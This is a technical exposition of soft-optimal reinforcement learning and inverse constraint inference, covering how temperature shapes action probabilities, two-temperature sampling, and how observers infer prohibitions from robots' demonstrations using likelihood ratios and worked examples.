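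The result need not be an even mixture of optimal actions, because entropy from later steps also counts. In a three-state example from the same paper, with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the learned policy collapsed onto one of two equally good actions. The lower limit on the probability of an optimal action implies that an exact solution would still take the other with probability at least 1/1,024.

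This can undermine a reference policy that a designer chose for safety. Jhaveri and colleagues consider an action that the designer wants the agent to take only when necessary, such as using a controversial phrase. Removing it from the reference policy would rule it out even when it is needed, so the designer gives it a small probability instead. In the two-district example, suppose the way north crosses a school playground and the reference policy goes north 0.1% of the time, then picks routes evenly. At low temperatures, the robot still goes north 34% of the time because it can follow the reference policy there without losing any reward. With a discount factor of 0.95, it goes north 99.8% of the time.

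Their remedy is to use two temperatures. The agent solves the soft equation at a low temperature σ and then chooses actions at a higher temperature τ:

π(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) exp( Q_σ(s,a)/τ )

Here Q_σ is the soft value at temperature σ. In finite problems, future entropy or divergence changes the values by an amount proportional to σ, so its effect on the choice is proportional to σ/τ. If σ falls faster than τ, for example as τ², it disappears. With an even reference policy, the robot goes north 65% of the time when τ is 0.1 and 51.6% when τ is 0.01. With the reference policy that avoids the playground, the robot's rate of going north approaches the intended 0.1%.

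The limit is the reference policy restricted to the optimal actions and rescaled. If the reference is uniform, every optimal action has a limiting probability of at least 1/|A|, so an auditor can choose any ε below that and recover the hard list by lowering the temperatures. The drawback is that the policy is not soft-optimal at temperature τ. It also spreads probability evenly within each state, whereas the ordinary limit maximizes randomness over the whole future.

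The difference can matter even when no action is forbidden. In another of their examples, an agent can choose between a certain return of 2 and an even chance of 4 or nothing. Both are optimal, so the hard list contains neither, but the two limits gave different distributions of returns. Rounding also matters in such experiments. Jhaveri and colleagues solved for values at temperatures as low as 10⁻⁹, then chose actions at either the same temperature or its square root, about 3 × 10⁻⁵. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers just above 2 are about 2 × 10⁻⁷ apart. An error of that size multiplies the odds between tied actions by more than e²⁰⁰ at the lower temperature and by less than 1.01 at the higher one. They found that using two temperatures made the policies more stable, but not immune to rounding.

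### Continuous actions

Several of these results can fail when actions are continuous. The theorem about which policy remains concerns how often each state and action occur together, and Jhaveri and colleagues point out that, outside finite problems, these joint frequencies can converge even if the action probabilities in each state do not. Their theorem about two temperatures assumes that the reference policy gives the exactly optimal actions at least some fixed positive probability in every state. A uniform distribution over a range violates this assumption if only one action is optimal, because it gives any single point zero probability.

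Optimal actions also lose their guaranteed minimum probability. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms and then picks a number x between −1 and 1, with a reference policy that is uniform at both stages. In the first room, every number gives a reward of 10. In the second, the reward is 10 − x². The best reward in each room is 10, so neither room is forbidden, but collecting the full reward in the second requires more precision as the temperature falls. The agent chooses the second room 8.1% of the time at temperature 0.01, 0.9% at 0.0001 and 0.09% at 0.000001, and the probability tends to zero. The product τ log π still tends to zero, so it correctly shows no gap. Using two temperatures also works here, although the theorem does not cover this case. With τ at 0.01 and σ at 0.0001, the agent chooses the second room 48.8% of the time.

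Prohibitions on ranges of actions need particular care. Suppose a car's best steering angle is 0 and an angle x is worth −x², with x again between −1 and 1. Every angle above 0 has a positive gap, so the hard list contains them all. But the soft-optimal policy is symmetric around 0, so it steers above 0 half the time at every temperature. For a range of actions, τ log π tends to minus the smallest gap in the range as τ goes to 0, or to minus the value the gaps approach if there is no smallest one. For angles above 0, that value is zero. The probability of steering above 0.1, where the gap is more than 0.01, does fall with temperature, from 7.9% at temperature 0.01 to about 4 in a million at 0.001.

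## Inferring prohibitions from what an agent does not do

An auditor who knows a reward can calculate how often an agent will take each action, but an observer who has only a record of the agent's behaviour must infer what produced that behaviour. If the delivery robot has never crossed the flower bed, its designer may have prohibited the route, or crossings may be too rare to have happened yet. Researchers call the task of telling these cases apart constraint inference. They usually assume the observer knows the environment and the reward but not the constraints.

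### A hundred trips without a crossing

Suppose the observer knows that the road is worth 10, the detour 9 and the flower bed 5. A hard-optimal robot would avoid the flower bed even if crossing it were allowed, so a million trips without a crossing would be no evidence of a prohibition. But if the path across the flower bed were worth 12 and the robot took the road even once, something must have ruled the path out. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) describes an earlier method by Chou and colleagues that uses this reasoning. It searches for trajectories that would have earned more than the demonstrated ones and infers that a constraint blocks them.

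With a soft-optimal robot, the evidence is a matter of degree. Let p be the probability that the robot crosses the flower bed on a given trip if it is allowed to. A prohibition removes the route and shares out its probability among the others in proportion, which multiplies the probability of each by 1/(1 − p). A record of n trips without a crossing is therefore

1 / (1 − p)^n

times as likely if the robot is under a prohibition as it is if the robot is free to cross. This number is the likelihood ratio in favour of a prohibition.

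| Temperature τ | Chance of crossing per trip | Likelihood ratio after 100 trips | Trips needed to exclude this chance at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.004% | 1.004 | 75,000 |
| 1 | 0.49% | 1.6 | 610 |
| 2 | 4.9% | 146 | 61 |

The reward and the record are the same in every row. An observer who initially gave the prohibition a 10% chance would raise it to 15% if τ is 1 and to 94% if τ is 2.

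The last column is based on the chance that a robot free to cross makes no crossing in n trips. That chance is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. The likelihood ratio reaches 20 at the same point.

Only decisions in the relevant state count towards n. In the earlier loading dock example, the robot went to the dock on 0.70% of trips and drove off the edge on 4.7% of those visits. An observer would need about 60 visits to rule out that rate, or about 9,000 trips.

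An observer who can choose the robot's tasks can learn much faster. For example, a new destination might make the path across the flower bed worth 10, the same as the road. At temperature 1, a robot that is free to cross would then do so on 42% of trips, and the observer would need six trips instead of 610. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) develops this idea for tasks with continuous states. Its method repeatedly picks start and goal points for which a demonstration should reduce uncertainty about the constraint.

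### Constraints as missing trajectories

Scobee and Sastry apply the same reasoning to tasks with many steps. They assume that the environment is deterministic and that the agent follows a trajectory ξ with probability

P(ξ) = exp( R(ξ)/τ ) / Z

where R(ξ) is the trajectory's total reward and Z is the sum of the exponentials over all feasible trajectories. (In the paper, the temperature is absorbed into the reward.) A constraint is a set of state-action pairs that the agent must never produce. Imposing it removes those actions, along with any action that leads to a state with no permitted actions left. Every trajectory that contains a removed action becomes infeasible, and the others keep their relative odds.

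Let q be the probability that an unconstrained agent would follow one of the trajectories the constraint removes. Removing them reduces Z to (1 − q)Z, so N demonstrations become 1/(1 − q)^N times as likely if the constraint allows all of them. If it excludes even one, their likelihood drops to zero. When all candidate constraints are equally plausible beforehand, the most likely is therefore the one with the largest q that excludes no demonstration.

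Without further restrictions, the best constraint would prohibit everything that the demonstrators happened not to do. Scobee and Sastry therefore consider only small constraints, each of which rules out one state, one action or one feature, such as a type of terrain. A greedy algorithm then builds up a list:

1. For each candidate, calculate the share of trajectories that would include it at least once.
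2. Add the candidate with the largest share, provided that no demonstration includes it.
3. Recalculate the shares with the new constraint in place, and repeat.

After i rounds, the constraints on the list remove at least a fraction 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i of the probability that the best set of i constraints would remove. This fraction is 75% after two rounds and never less than 63%.

The algorithm stops when the next constraint would do too little to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and predicted distributions of trajectories. Scobee and Sastry require a reduction of more than 0.1. Under their formula the reduction equals −log(1 − q), where q is the share of the trajectories expected at that point that the constraint would remove, so the algorithm adds a constraint only if q is more than 9.5%.

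They chose this measure because it does not depend on the number of demonstrations, but the strength of the evidence does depend on that number. At temperature 2, the delivery robot would cross the flower bed on 4.9% of trips if it were free to, so the algorithm would never list the flower bed as a constraint, even after a million trips without a crossing. With only five demonstrations, it could add a constraint that removes 10% of trajectories, even though the likelihood ratio is just 1.7.

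### A grid and an obstacle on the floor

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, can move in eight directions, and loses reward in proportion to the distance it travels to the bottom-right corner. The true constraints included states, actions and a feature. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found constraints of all three kinds, all of them correct.

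The inference method missed a prohibition on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever make that move, so its absence from the demonstrations was unsurprising. More demonstrations would not have helped, because the stopping rule depends on the move's predicted frequency under the model.

They also varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging ten random samples for each setting. Lower thresholds produced more false constraints, and more demonstrations produced fewer. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model matched the data closely but contained many false constraints. The formula predicts this, because if a tenth of trajectories pass through a state, there is a 35% chance that ten demonstrations all miss it.

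In the second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor, which Scobee and Sastry divided into cells one foot square. They had already fitted a reward to people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm correctly inferred that something blocked the middle of the room. It marked only some of the obstacle's cells, but these made the rest unlikely to be visited. It also marked three cells that were not part of the obstacle. A lower threshold might have found the missing cells, but it could also have added more false ones.

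The method can infer a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. If the delivery robot skids into the flower bed once in a million trips, the algorithm can no longer infer that the flower bed is forbidden.

### What behaviour reveals about the reward

If the observer doesn't know the reward either, a policy with full support is much more informative than a hard-optimal one. For any two actions in a state, the softmax formula gives

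Q_soft(s,a) − Q_soft(s,b) = τ log( π(a|s) / π(b|s) )

At temperature 1, the delivery robot's choice probabilities show that the road is worth 1 more than the detour and 5 more than the flower bed. If the robot were hard-optimal, its choices would show only that the road is best. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that an observer could then explain the behaviour by giving the chosen action any positive reward and all others zero.

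A policy with full support provably determines the reward up to shaping if the observer knows the temperature. If the temperature is unknown, so is the scale of the reward. Because shaping remains undetermined, the observer can't tell whether an action is rewarding in itself or because of what follows.

Observing the same agent under two discount factors can resolve this ambiguity up to a constant. In the loading-dock example, without discounting, the robot goes to the dock on 0.70% of trips under both the original and the shaped reward. With a discount factor of ½, it would go on 0.06% of trips under the original reward and 0.25% under the shaped one. Cao and colleagues show that observing the agent in sufficiently different environments can also resolve the ambiguity.

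These results require every probability to be positive. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that under other regularizers, such as the sparse Tsallis entropy behind sparsemax, the policy generally does not determine the reward up to shaping. For example, a sparsemax robot with a regularization weight of 2 takes the road on 75% of trips, the detour on 25%, and never crosses the flower bed. An observer can calculate that the road is worth exactly 1 more than the detour, but only that it is worth at least 1.5 more than the flower bed.

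A limit on expected cost causes a similar problem. A robot at temperature 1 that crosses the flower bed on 0.1% of trips might be limited to that rate, or it might be penalized 1.59 per crossing. If the value of crossing then rises from 5 to 8, the limited robot still crosses on 0.1% of trips, while the penalized robot crosses on 2.0%. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that predicting behaviour under new dynamics and constraints requires knowing the true reward up to a constant.

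No finite reward can make a soft-optimal policy give an available action a probability of exactly zero. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the more general result that, in a given environment, soft-optimal policies for all bounded rewards give probability zero to the same sets of trajectories. If an agent's true probabilities contain an additional zero, the observer must explain it with something other than a bounded reward, such as a missing action.

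A finite record cannot establish that a probability is exactly zero, and a large penalty explains the absence of crossings almost as well as a prohibition does. At temperature 2, a penalty of 5 makes a record of 100 trips without a crossing 96 times as likely as no penalty does. A penalty of 10 makes that record 141 times as likely, and a prohibition makes it 146 times as likely. The fit keeps improving as the penalty grows, so no finite penalty maximizes the likelihood.

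Small samples also make the estimated gaps unreliable for rare actions. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies how errors in an estimated policy carry over into the reward. At temperature 1, the robot should cross the flower bed about five times in 1,000 trips. If it crosses only three times, the estimated gap is too large by about 0.5. In 100 trips, there is a 61% chance that it never crosses, which would make the estimated gap infinite.

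### Learning constraints with neural networks

The greedy algorithm checks every state and action separately, which is impossible when they are continuous. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) instead trains a neural network to estimate whether each state-action pair is permitted. The method repeatedly trains an agent to earn reward under the current constraints, then adjusts the network to permit what the demonstrators did and prohibit what only the agent did. An extra term in the training objective discourages unnecessary constraints.

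The network is meant to learn strict prohibitions, but its output always lies strictly between 0 and 1, so every action has some cost. No policy could meet a cost budget of zero, so Anwar and colleagues set a very small positive one. The trained agent therefore has a limit on expected cost instead of a true prohibition.

Anwar and colleagues tested their method on two simulated robots that move backwards more easily than forwards but were prohibited from going more than three units back. Their method and a variant of a standard imitation method both matched the demonstrators' performance. When they transferred the constraints learned from one robot, a four-legged "ant", to an ant with two disabled legs and to a simple point-shaped robot, only their method still reached the level of an expert. With the imitation method and a plain classifier, agents committed no violations but earned less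 reward than an agent that ignored the constraints, apparently because the learned constraints prohibited too much.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) also trains a classifier to separate the states a learner visits from those an expert visits. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the two sets can overlap, which slows training and can cause the classifier to label safe states as prohibited. They also note that several constraints can explain the same demonstrations equally well. Methods therefore usually select the smallest, which may leave out real prohibitions that did not affect the demonstrators' behaviour.

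In *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025) train a maximum-entropy policy to comply with the constraints that experts demonstrate, and report success with several types of constraint at once. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) applies constraint learning to collision avoidance by a quadcopter and a swimming robot.

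### Learning penalties instead

*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) fits a penalty for each state, action and feature instead of removing any of them. The method, MESC-IRL, can therefore learn from demonstrators who sometimes break a rule. It also handles environments with random outcomes, which the paper tests by replacing 10% of the agent's actions with random ones.

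To compare their results with strict prohibitions, they convert each penalty w into a probability that the item is constrained:

ζ = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(w − σ)/σ ) )

where σ is a pooled standard deviation of the original and learned rewards. An item without a penalty gets 27%, and one with a penalty of σ gets 50%. When they counted anything above 60% as a prohibition, the method did about as well as Scobee and Sastry's on the 9-by-9 grid, or better. Glazier and colleagues describe ζ as a degree of confidence, but it measures the size of the penalty. The number of demonstrations does not appear in the formula, so the same penalty gets the same confidence after ten demonstrations as after a thousand if σ is unchanged.

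In tests on random grids, the method added almost no false constraints, even with few demonstrations. However, every penalty in these tests was 50, which at temperature 1 divides the odds of a path by about 5 × 10²¹. The constraints were therefore practically hard, and the tests show little about how well the method recovers mild penalties. Glazier and colleagues also did not count missed constraints, because demonstrations contain no information about blocked states that no sensible path goes near. It is fair not to blame the algorithm for missing these, but a low rate of false constraints doesn't mean that it found all the real ones. Someone who relies on it to keep a robot safe may care more about the constraints it missed.

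Penalties and prohibitions also differ in new situations. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the shortest path is worth 10, but an expert always takes the second shortest, worth 9. Either a prohibition on the shortest path or a penalty of 2 for taking it explains this. In a new environment where the second path is worth only 7, a hard-optimal agent with the prohibition still takes the second path. An agent with the penalty takes the shortest path, which is worth 8 after the penalty.

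### When the noise model is wrong

Liu and colleagues state the assumption behind most of these methods, which is that an expert takes every permitted action, even a poor one, with positive probability. An observer also has to know those probabilities, because the likelihood ratio depends on how often an unconstrained agent would have taken the missing action. If the model overestimates this rate, the observer will infer prohibitions that do not exist.

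The table shows three ways this can happen. In the first, the observer assumes the wrong temperature for the delivery robot. In the second, the agent in the earlier stop-or-enter task makes Boltzmann choices over ordinary values at temperature 1, but the observer assumes that it is soft-optimal. In the third, a robot at temperature 1 can take a road worth 10 or a risky route that is equally likely to be worth 12 or 2. The observer applies the trajectory formula and multiplies each trajectory's exponential by the probability of its chance outcomes. The lucky outcome dominates the sum, which makes the risky route look attractive.

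| Observer's mistake | Record | Correct likelihood ratio | Observer's likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes τ = 2 instead of 1 | 100 trips without the flower bed | 1.6 | 146 |
| Counts future entropy that the agent ignores | 5 rounds without entering | 4.8 | 2,200 |
| Treats lucky outcomes as if the agent could choose them | 10 trips without the risky route | 1.6 | 5 million |

An agent without any prohibition would produce these records with probabilities of 61%, 21% and 62%, so none of them would be surprising. Yet in each case the observer would be almost certain that a prohibition exists.

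Later methods address the third mistake. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their formula is exact only in deterministic environments and suggest using causal entropy instead, which accounts for an agent being unable to control the random outcomes of its actions. According to Liu and colleagues' survey, McPherson and colleagues did this in 2021 for finite sets of states and actions, and Baert and colleagues did it in 2023 for continuous ones.

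An observer can sometimes detect a wrong temperature from the agent's other choices. In 100 trips without a crossing, the delivery robot should split its trips between the road and the detour about 73 to 27 if τ is 1, and 62 to 38 if τ is 2. A split of 73 to 27 is about 13 times as likely at the lower temperature as at the higher one. But this check uses common choices to predict rare ones, and it works only if the softmax formula holds for both. If the noise is normally distributed, terrible actions are much rarer than the formula predicts, and their absence is weaker evidence of a prohibition.

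The calculation also assumes that trips are independent. If a 0.5% crossing rate describes a fleet in which one robot in 200 always crosses, then 610 trips by one robot are no more informative than a single trip.

Direct experimental evidence on these errors is limited. Scobee and Sastry's grid demonstrations came from the model their algorithm assumes, so that test could not reveal a problem with the model. The study with volunteers could have revealed one, and it produced three false constraints, but the small sample or the coarse grid may also have caused them.

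Errors can also arise when the list of candidate constraints is too narrow. Ding and Xue (2022), in *X-MEN*, consider rules about whole paths, such as spending at least half of the steps inside a marked area, which no ban on a single state or action can express. In their experiments, at least 60% of the trajectories from competing methods, including Scobee and Sastry's, broke the constraints. Their own method's trajectories broke none, but it was given the constraints and did not have to infer them.

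*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids the noise model by inferring what is permitted instead of what is prohibited. It assumes that every demonstrated policy keeps its expected costs within unknown limits. Any mixture of these policies also stays within the limits, because its expected costs are a weighted average of theirs. If one acceptable robot never crosses the flower bed and another crosses on 0.5% of trips, a robot that alternates between their policies is also acceptable. Without further assumptions, no policy outside this set of mixtures is certain to be safe, because some limits that fit the demonstrations would exclude it.

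This guarantee does not depend on a temperature or on the demonstrators' rewards, but to provide it, the method leaves harmless routes off the list until demonstrations cover them. Lindner and colleagues prove that the method eventually finds the best safe policy if the demonstrators choose their policies by the softmax formula. However, the number of demonstrations shown to be sufficient grows roughly as exp( d/(τ(1 − γ)) ), where d is the number of features that determine the costs. With two features, a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a temperature τ of 1, this factor alone is about 500 million.
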